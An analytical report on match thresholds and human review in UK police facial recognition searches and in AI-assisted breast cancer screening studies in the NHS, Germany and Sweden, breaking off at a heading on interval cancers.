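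| Group | 0.9 to 0.8: extra correct | 0.9 to 0.8: extra false | 0.8 to 0.7: extra correct | 0.8 to 0.7: extra false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 23 | 30 | 8 | 450 |
| Asian men | 6 | 53 | 4 | 333 |
| Black women | 93 | 99 | 3 | 617 |
| Black men | 159 | 4 | 10 | 264 |
| White women | 65 | 1 | 9 | 148 |
| White men | 83 | 0 | 10 | 84 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 seems worthwhile for the police when they are searching for a Black man or a white person, but not for an Asian man. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 adds very few correct matches in any group. The strictest setting also produced unequal results, missing 17% of the Black men in the database but only 1% of the Asian men.

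The balance depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database. Suppose that person is there in 300 of every 1,000 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software would find 276 of those people and return no false matches in the other 700 searches. At 0.8 it would find 297, with false matches in 19 of the other searches. At 0.7 it would find 299, with false matches in 228. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore adds two correct matches and 209 searches that return only the wrong people.

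The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) have refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the Home Office wrote that at the police setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reached 99% only at 0.8, so the police setting is probably 0.8 or lower.

### From the test to the real database

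The police database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. At the same threshold, false matches are therefore likely to be more common in police work than in the laboratory.

The groups also differ greatly in size. If custody photos follow the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, a database of 19 million photos would include about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the probe image, so the larger database could raise the false match rate much more for white men than for Black women. The gap between groups in real searches may therefore be narrower than in the test, or at least different.

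The results also depend on whose pictures police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the people in the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested. Black and Asian people make up about 18% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.7 they were 56% of the wrong people at the top of the list. This is partly because two-thirds of the photos in the test database were of Black or Asian people.

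False matches affect people whose photos are in the database, not the unknown person in the probe image. Only people whom police have detained can appear on the list, and someone arrested once, years ago, can appear repeatedly.

### A month at the higher setting

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, draws on police documents that journalists obtained. It reports that the NPCC ordered a higher match threshold after the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

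The council acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit".

The fall is surprisingly large. In the laboratory, even the strictest threshold, 0.9, lost only about 8% of correct matches, but police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. One explanation is that most of the lost leads were false. Suppose the software still found 92% of the people who were in the database, as it did in the laboratory, and every lead at the higher setting was correct. Then only about 15% of searches were for somebody in the database. At the lower setting, at most 15 of every 56 searches with a potential match could have included the right person, and the other 41 would have returned only wrong people.

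The other explanation is picture quality. The volunteers' photos were sharp and detailed, with the whole face in the frame. A face in a dark CCTV frame may score well below 0.9 against the same person's custody photo. If so, many of the lost leads were real, and the forces had a good reason to complain.

Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but Wilding and Boffey's figures can't separate them because they count potential matches, not confirmed ones. The number of correct identifications at each setting would be the best evidence. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive results from 4,006 searches, or 2%, which suggests that confirmed matches may be a small minority. These figures cover a child abuse image database as well as the Police National Database, and the 81 may leave out unrecorded successes.

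Searches have since become more likely to return a possible match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites an official inspection that counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The rise from 56% could reflect a lower threshold, clearer pictures or a different way of counting.

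### The dispute over the lower setting

Police argue that a missed match is worse than a false one. If the software leaves out a rapist's photo, the investigation may end there, but an officer can reject an innocent person's photo. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes one search that led to an identification within 10 minutes and an arrest within 24 hours, and another that identified a man who later admitted 79 burglaries. These examples show that the searches can be very useful, but not that the lower threshold was necessary, because a clear match would have passed the higher one too.

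In 2025 the police inspectorate also urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check available images against the database before closing any investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025).

Critics object that the police knew about the bias and chose the setting that made it worse. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, called this "deeply troubling". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches also waste police time, which makes it harder to see the dispute as a choice between rights and effectiveness.

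The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed the Home Office and police bodies had not told it about the bias earlier, despite regular contact. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

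Police could set different thresholds for different crimes. They could accept a long list of doubtful candidates in a murder inquiry, where detectives have time to examine each one, and use a stricter threshold for shoplifting. The laboratory notes that the number of candidates depends on the case and that different kinds of image may need different thresholds.

### How good is the human check?

The official response to the bias is that trained people check every candidate. The Home Office says this safeguard existed before the test, and police have since reissued their training and guidance. If operators rejected nearly every wrong candidate, a low threshold would take up some staff time but do little harm to innocent people.

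But nobody seems to have published how often operators catch wrong candidates or mistakenly reject right ones. The laboratory limited its test to the software, and the Home Office describes the operators' check without giving an error rate. Without these two rates, nobody can work out which threshold gives the best result after review.

The operator's comparison is harder than matching two random faces, because the software has searched millions of photos for the ones that look most like the probe. The operator can't always rely on the software's score either. The volunteers in the laboratory test included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but comparisons between them scored as high as typical comparisons of two photos of the same person.

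Even a very good check could let many mistakes through at this scale. Suppose 10,000 searches a month each return one candidate, and it is always the wrong person. A check that caught 99% of these errors would still pass 100 wrong people a month to the investigating officer, and one that caught 90% would pass 1,000.

The second check should reduce these numbers, but it isn't independent of the first. The investigating officer receives the photo only after a trained colleague has confirmed the match, so the officer may be influenced by both automation bias and trust in a specialist. Other evidence protects the person better if it has nothing to do with their face, such as a phone record that places them elsewhere. If a witness picks the candidate out of a set of photos, the resemblance that misled the software may also have misled the witness.

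If most candidates are wrong, operators may also get used to rejecting them and miss the right person, much as people searching for rare targets become more likely to say the target is absent. Rejecting more candidates would protect innocent people but lose some of the leads that the lower threshold was meant to provide.

In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published the results of an inspection that the Home Office had requested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the official name for these searches.) Some did too little further checking before acting on a potential match. In a few cases, officers relied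 too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which make reliable matches less likely. Police had kept some custody photos they should have deleted, so the software could still return the people in them.

These findings show that the human check sometimes failed and that practice did not always match the written procedure, but they don't show how often. Similarly, police in New York skipped a supervisor's check in about a third of roughly 26,000 face searches, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026).

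### Wrongful arrests

According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database as of November 2025. This is some evidence that the checks prevent the worst outcome. The police commissioners were less reassured and said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

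An arrest figure also leaves out people police questioned or investigated and then dropped as suspects. Nobody knows how many there were. CaraComp notes that the inspectors found police did not always log their searches. People who never learn that a face match made them a suspect also can't complain about it.

The best-known British misidentification involved a different system, live cameras, which wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London. Thompson says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He was not arrested, but he took legal action against the Metropolitan Police. The case shows that police can stop someone on a false match even when an officer can compare the faces in person.

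Police do count how many live-camera alerts are correct. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. Correct matches would be harder to count in searches of old images, because an investigation can take months and may never establish who was in the picture. But testing the operators would be fairly easy. The laboratory's volunteers agreed to let their photos be used in further evaluations for policing, so researchers could give operators real candidate lists, some with the right person and some with only lookalikes, and count how often the operators miss the right person or choose a lookalike.

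### The replacement software and the planned law

A better algorithm could reduce false matches without losing leads, which changing the threshold cannot do. The police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm instead. In December 2025 it planned an operational test for early 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) said forces could start using the replacement "from next year".

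The replacement appears to be an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office chose for a new national face-matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the same laboratory tested this algorithm and that, within a range of thresholds, it found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches in any group. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the Home Office calls the new algorithm "without bias", which is too strong a conclusion from one test. If poor CCTV images lower the scores of correct matches, forces may again ask for a lower threshold, possibly one outside the range where the test found no errors.

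The government also plans a law on police use of face recognition and an independent watchdog, which could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. If the results had to be published, such testing would have made the 2024 findings public sooner. But testing the algorithm alone would again leave out the officers who check its matches. The announcement also does not mention who would set the match threshold or whether police would have to disclose it.

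## Breast screening in the NHS: recalibrated thresholds and overruled cancers

Breast screening has figures on human review that police face searches lack, because the UK's National Health Service (NHS) keeps old mammograms (breast X-rays) and knows which women later developed cancer. In March 2026 the journal *Nature Cancer* published two papers on a Google AI system that reads mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the system on past screens and then ran it in working clinics. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what happened when experienced readers made the final decision on the women it flagged. Google employees co-wrote both papers with NHS and university researchers.

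### Two readers and a panel

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two trained readers look at each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether she should come back for more tests. In some services the second reader knows the first reader's decision.

Doubtful cases go to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel looks at the images again and makes the final decision. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), the NHS's rules, lets each service choose which cases to send. Some send only those on which the two readers disagree, and others send every case that either reader flagged.

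An arbitration panel can't find a cancer that both readers missed, because nobody sends it those images. The NHS guidance therefore says that arbitration can raise specificity but not sensitivity. Arbitration is meant to spare healthy women unnecessary tests while missing as few cancers as possible.

Diagnostic Imaging describes a study of 805,206 women at 33 UK centres in which double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and called back fewer women. An AI that replaces one reader should therefore perform as well as two readers with arbitration, which is harder than matching one radiologist. The NHS is interested in AI because it is short of radiologists. Warren and colleagues put the shortage at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028.

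### The AI on past screens

Kelly and colleagues started with 25,000 women from each of five screening services, most of whom had attended in 2015 or 2016. After exclusions, such as women with breast implants, 115,973 remained. The researchers counted 2,001 cancers diagnosed within 39 months, which is the three-year gap between screens plus some time for late appointments. The NHS had found 876 at the original screen and 789 at the next one. The other 336 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screens, usually after the woman notices a symptom.

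The AI flagged 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because a cancer diagnosed three years later counts as a miss, even if it was invisible at the time. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

The AI did especially well on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for a reader to compare. It flagged 7.1% of them, while the first reader flagged 11.8%. Across all the women, it raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 than the first reader did. O'Hare, announcing the results for Imperial College London, wrote that the AI "had fewer false positives", which was true of first screens but not overall.

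### Nearly twice as many flags in working clinics

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the AI at 12 sites belonging to two London services. It read the mammograms of 9,266 women, usually within 20 minutes of the screen, but its results did not affect anyone's care.

The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service, using older images from that service. They chose the highest sensitivity that seemed to keep the number of flags manageable. With those thresholds, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers.

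The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If the AI read all their mammograms, a rise in its flag rate from 6.5% to 12% would add about 115,000 flags a year.

The AI's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. That is possible because AUC ignores the threshold: if newer images pushed every woman's score up a little, it would hardly change, but the AI would flag more healthy women. (This AUC treats each breast separately and counts only cancers diagnosed within about three months, so it is not comparable with the 39-month sensitivity.)

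Kelly and colleagues name three likely reasons for the shift: clinics' newer X-ray machines, more selective human readers and a different mix of women. The machines seem to be the main cause. More selective readers widen the gap between the AI and the humans but can't change the AI's scores. A different mix of women could raise the flag rate, but probably not by this much, since the AI flagged only 7.1% of even first-time attenders in the old data.

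In the old data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on the machine it replaced. Only 4,692 of the old screens came from the newer machine, too few to have much effect on the average. Anyone who knew which machines the London sites were using in 2023 might have predicted a rate of about 11%. The paper doesn't break down the live results by machine, though, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

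*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the research, presents the discovery of the shift as a success of the live test. That is reasonable, since no woman had an unnecessary test because of the shift. A service that had started using the AI without a live test would have learned of the shift from its arbitration panels.

### Resetting the threshold

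After about two weeks, the researchers raised both thresholds. They wanted the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the number with two human readers.

| Women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
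| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Service 1 narrowly met the first goal. Service 2 missed it by more than 3 points. With 2,320 women in the first period there, random error in the AI's flag rate would be only about 1.3 points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole miss. Kelly and colleagues report large weekly swings for both the AI and the human readers, which make it hard to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. The goal also changed, because the first readers at service 2 flagged fewer women in the second period than in the first.

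More seriously, the researchers had to adjust the thresholds without knowing which women had cancer. They used the flag rate instead, which does not measure missed cancers. A woman with cancer whose score now falls just below the threshold may not be diagnosed for another three years. The live test included only 73 cancers found at screening. Even if one threshold had applied to all of them, an estimated sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

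Recalibration can therefore keep the workload under control, but it can't quickly confirm that the new setting is safe. Kelly and colleagues recommend introducing the AI in phases and monitoring it continuously. They expect that a new threshold can make up for moderate changes, but that a large change in the images may require retraining the model. They also suggest converting the model's scores into calibrated probabilities, which might make it easier to set comparable thresholds at different sites.

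### What the panels changed

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from two London centres. After exclusions, they had 45,602 women, 723 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. They put every woman's screen through both a human arm, which combined the original decisions of her first and second readers, and an AI arm, which replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's.

Each centre then applied its normal rule to decide which cases needed arbitration. This produced 8,732 cases, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Twenty-two accredited readers decided them in pairs. Each pair looked at the woman's current mammograms and any earlier ones, and then at the original readers' notes. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores.

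| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
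| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The columns headed "before arbitration" count a woman as flagged if either reader flagged her. The 65.4% in the AI arm is therefore the combined result of the AI and the first human reader.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the cancers, 17% more than the human arm's 403. After people reviewed the flags in arbitration, the lead fell to nine cancers, 356 to 347. Kelly and colleagues had calculated that using the AI as second reader would increase the number of cancers detected by 17.7% or more, but their calculation did not include arbitration.

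The panels in the AI arm also dismissed about 3,900 false alarms, roughly 33 for every cancer they dismissed. In the end, the AI arm called back 3.9% of women and the human arm 4.2%. Neither this difference nor the small lead in cancers detected was statistically significant.

The study's formal conclusion is that the AI arm was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the human arm by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. That is very generous for specificity, because the AI arm could have called back about 2,200 more healthy women than the human arm and still been within it. The actual result was much better. Warren and colleagues accept that future studies should consider different margins for the two measures.

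The AI cut the number of ordinary readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images it couldn't process. But it increased arbitrations by 142% (from 891 to 2,158) at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre where panels already reviewed every flag. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that readers would still save 36% of their time at the first centre and 44% at the second. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the staff who save time may not be able to join the panels.

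More cases went to arbitration because the AI's decisions differed from the first reader's more often than the second reader's had. The Sky News report *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (Manthorpe, 2026) attributes the extra arbitrations to doctors who found it harder to trust the AI, but trust can't explain them, because the centres' rules selected the cases before any panel saw the AI's output.

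### The 93 overruled cancers

The panels overruled 2,307 (74%) of the AI's 3,124 flags on women without cancer. They also overruled 93 flags on women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it.

The paper doesn't report how many correct AI flags reached the panels, but the number was at most 372, because 584 of the arbitrated cases were cancers and at least 212 of those were in the human arm. The panels therefore wrongly overruled at least 25% of these flags. That rate is high, but the panels still corrected about 25 times as many errors as they introduced, because false alarms made up most of the queue.

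That comparison gives every error the same weight. An unnecessary call-back means worry, more X-rays and sometimes a biopsy, while a dismissed cancer may grow for up to three years before anyone finds it. A screening programme has to decide how many unnecessary call-backs it would accept to find one more cancer early, and that number can't be determined from the study.

The NHS had found 13 of the 93 cancers at the original screen. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 came to light at the next screen. Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the women. Warren and colleagues compared these locations with the AI's boxes:

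- in 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else
- in 20, it had marked the cancer but also other places
- in 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another
- in 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly

In the last group, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong area, so a panel that saw healthy tissue inside the box had some reason to reject the flag. Some of these flags may have been correct by chance. The AI flagged 7% of women without cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers. It flagged about 105. When Warren and colleagues counted only boxes in the right place, the AI's sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 27% to 16%.

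The 24 cancers with a single, correct box are harder to explain. Earlier mammograms may have misled the panels in some cases. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that looked the same three years ago is reassuring, and the readers knew the AI doesn't compare images over time.

Too many boxes may have distracted the panels in other cases. The overruled cancers averaged 1.27 wrongly placed boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all cancers. The panels also had no explanation of why the AI had marked an area and no score to separate a strong suspicion from a weak one. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 thought it marked too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

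Warren and colleagues offer these explanations as possibilities. Manthorpe goes further, writing that the researchers often attributed the overruling to confusion about the AI's approach. Xi and Golden write that panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on 93 cancers, but they leave out the 36 in which it had marked the wrong place. They use the result to argue for building trust and explaining the AI's decisions better. More trust would help with the 24 clearly marked cancers, but readers who simply accepted more flags would also call back more healthy women.

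The panels also sometimes wrongly agreed with the AI that a woman was normal. They dismissed 117 cancers in total in the AI arm. Subtracting the 93 leaves 24 that the first reader had flagged and the AI had not. Eleven of these were cancers that the NHS had found at the original screen. This could be automation bias, but panels in the human arm dismissed 56 cancers with no AI involved, so it may just reflect how strict arbitration is.

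### Judging decisions three years later

If the researchers had followed the women for only a few months, 80 of the 93 overruled cancers would have counted as false alarms that the panels had correctly dismissed. With the longer follow-up, they counted as missed opportunities. Longer follow-up is valuable because without it, an AI that finds cancer early looks no better than one that raises false alarms. But it also means judging the panels by information they could not have had.

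About 80% of interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, according to the NHS guidance *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). Another 13% show changes too subtle for most readers to detect, and most readers would have caught the remaining 7%. The overruled interval cancers may have been easier to see than average, since the AI flagged them, but Warren and colleagues did not sort them into these categories.

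Hindsight can also make a faint mark look obvious. The NHS therefore tells reviewers to examine the earlier mammograms before they see the images taken at diagnosis. It has a separate category for cancers "seen with hindsight", and it reserves "unsatisfactory" for cases in which every reviewer would have called the woman back.

Even a call-back might not have led to an earlier diagnosis. The clinic would have taken more images and perhaps done a biopsy, but it might still have missed a very small tumour, particularly if the AI had drawn its box around another part of the breast. No one can check this, because the women in the study had their original care years ago.

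### Limits of a reader study

The readers knew their decisions would not affect a patient, which may have made them more willing to dismiss a case, or less careful. The human arm gives some idea of how much a new panel can change the result. The NHS originally found 352 cancers at these screens. When the study's panels reviewed the human readers' flags again, they dismissed 26 of those cancers and called back 21 women whose cancers the NHS had diagnosed only later. The AI arm's final lead of nine cancers is small compared with these changes.

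This may make the totals differ from those in a working clinic, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the same group of readers arbitrated both arms under the same conditions.

The first readers' decisions also came from old records, so the study can't show how readers would behave if they knew an AI would read next. They might flag fewer doubtful cases or look less carefully.

Only one of the 22 readers on the panels had used AI for this work before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with the answers. With months of feedback, readers might learn which kinds of box to take seriously, but they might also become so used to false alarms that they dismiss more of the correct flags.

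### A trial with real patients

The NHS is now testing AI in screening that affects women's care. Zhang reported that the trial, called EDITH, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. Nearly 700,000 participants are planned, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The ISRCTN trial registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes three groups, which the researchers assign at random by clinic day. In the first, two people read the images, as usual. In the second, an AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI reads first, and its score determines whether one or two people read the images.

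People make the final decision in every group. Cases with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. Warren and colleagues had mentioned an alternative in which the AI's most confident flags would lead straight to a call-back that a panel could not overrule. EDITH's design is more cautious, but panels could again dismiss correct flags.

EDITH also sets stricter standards than the reader study did. AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women to count as a meaningful improvement. The nine extra cancers in Warren and colleagues' AI arm amount to 0.2 per 1,000. EDITH allows at most 2 extra call-backs per 1,000 women, whereas the reader study's 5-percentage-point margin would have allowed about 50.

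The trial will use several companies' AI tools and compare how well they work with different makes of X-ray machine. The comparison could matter a good deal for Siemens machines, which make up 16% of those in the NHS but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's AI. In the reader study, the AI arm's sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points below the human arm's, although that group included only 35 cancers.

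The researchers will record how often cases go to arbitration and how readers' behaviour varies with the AI tool, its threshold and the reader's experience. They will first compare how many cancers are found and how many women are called back. Counting interval cancers will take longer, because the last women are due to join in November 2028 and their three years of follow-up will run until late 2031.

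## Breast screening in Germany, Sweden and Spain: who reads which images

EDITH won't have figures on interval cancers for at least five years, but three other European screening programmes already have results from running AI on new mammograms. In all three, the AI's score determined how much human attention an image got. German radiologists saw a "normal" tag on some images and an alert late in the reading of others. In Sweden the score determined how many readers an image had, and in Spain it determined which images nobody would need to read.

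### Germany: a second look after the radiologist says no

In Germany, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to call her back. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could use either their usual software or a viewer with AI from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff co-wrote the paper. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

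The AI gives each woman's images a score from 0 to 1, and two thresholds divide the scale. Images below the lower threshold, about 60%, get a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. Images above the upper one, about 1.5%, trigger an alert only if the radiologist marks them as unsuspicious. The viewer then shows the area the AI found suspicious, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. Radiologists still read every image, so the AI never decides a case by itself.

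| Stage in the AI group | Women |
|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, after a radiologist had cleared the images | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman called back | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Of the women called back after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women called back in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most, but the other radiologist might have flagged some anyway. The 204 included 142 invasive cancers and 61 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

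Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study can't show how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check this after two to three years of follow-up. Radiologists accepted the alerts for another 536 women, but the consensus conferences decided not to call them back, turning down about half of the accepted alerts.

The missing number greatly affects the estimate of how often radiologists rejected correct alerts. If 1% of the rejected alerts were cancers, that would be about 12 women, and radiologists would have wrongly rejected roughly one correct alert in 18. If 6% were, the share would be a quarter, which is the minimum share for the NHS arbitration panels that overruled 93 cancers. Both estimates leave out any cancers that the conferences rejected. The true figure is unlikely to be zero. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes research by van Winkel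 and colleagues in which some AI flags that human readers didn't share turned out to be interval cancers or cancers found later.

### Sixteen seconds for a "normal" image

The median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those above the alert threshold. These times don't show how much time the AI saved, because the researchers could measure reading times only in Vara's viewer. Images that the AI tags as normal would probably be quicker to read even without the tag.

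Even at that speed, radiologists caught some of the AI's mistakes. They called back 1,905 women whose images the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 call-backs. Among the other women in the AI group, they found one cancer for every six call-backs.

The tag may also have caused some misses. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through Vara's viewer, the AI had scored the images in the background. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 women in that group whose images the AI classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group, instead of 20. Automation bias could produce this pattern, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false alarms through the same bias. But the numbers are small, and a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged image could have switched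 to the other software, which would have moved the cancer to the control group. Even if the tag caused the whole difference of about 16 cancers, the alerts led to many more diagnoses than that.

### Why the choice of viewer mattered

Some radiologists habitually switched software partway through their reading. They used Vara's viewer for all the images tagged normal, which it could show one after another, and then opened their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together, and because notes made in one program didn't display properly in another at the consensus conference.

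Radiologists had moved some of the images more likely to show cancer out of the AI group, which left it with more easy cases. The AI rated 59.4% of the images in its group as normal, against 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have made the AI look worse at finding cancer.

The researchers learned of the habit while they were collecting data, and changed their analysis. For each woman they estimated *p*, the probability that her images would be read with Vara's viewer, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI considered them normal. They then used overlap weighting:

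weight in the AI group = 1 − *p*

weight in the control group = *p*

Suppose a pair of radiologists used the viewer for 90 of every 100 images tagged normal. Each of those 90 images gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so each set has a total weight of 9. The method gives the most weight to radiologists who used both programs about equally, and little to those who nearly always used one.

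| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Call-backs, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Call-backs, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and called back slightly fewer women. The call-back result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rate was 16% higher with AI. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, then repeated the analysis several other ways and got similar results. That makes the finding fairly convincing, but weighting can't correct for a reason to switch that neither the tag nor the choice of radiologists captures.

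More than half of the gain was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Sweden: one reader or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading supported by Transpara, an AI product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The trial included 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

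Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The makers had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% got a 10, so fewer women than expected had two readers.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks around suspicious areas were hidden, and they were supposed to turn these on after finishing their own reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Readers tend to miss rare targets, and knowing from a high score that cancer is less rare among these images should counter that tendency. A low score should discourage needless call-backs.

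The radiologists also had instructions to call back every woman with a score in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these 655 women, so they evidently didn't act on the score alone. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' freedom to overrule a high score with keeping false alarms down.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
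|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI arm therefore found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The advantage may have grown with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final rates of 6.4 and 5.0 imply that the AI arm found roughly 60% more cancers among the remaining 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and coming to trust it. But the remaining women had only about 150 cancers, so chance may have exaggerated the change.

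### Interval cancers in the final results

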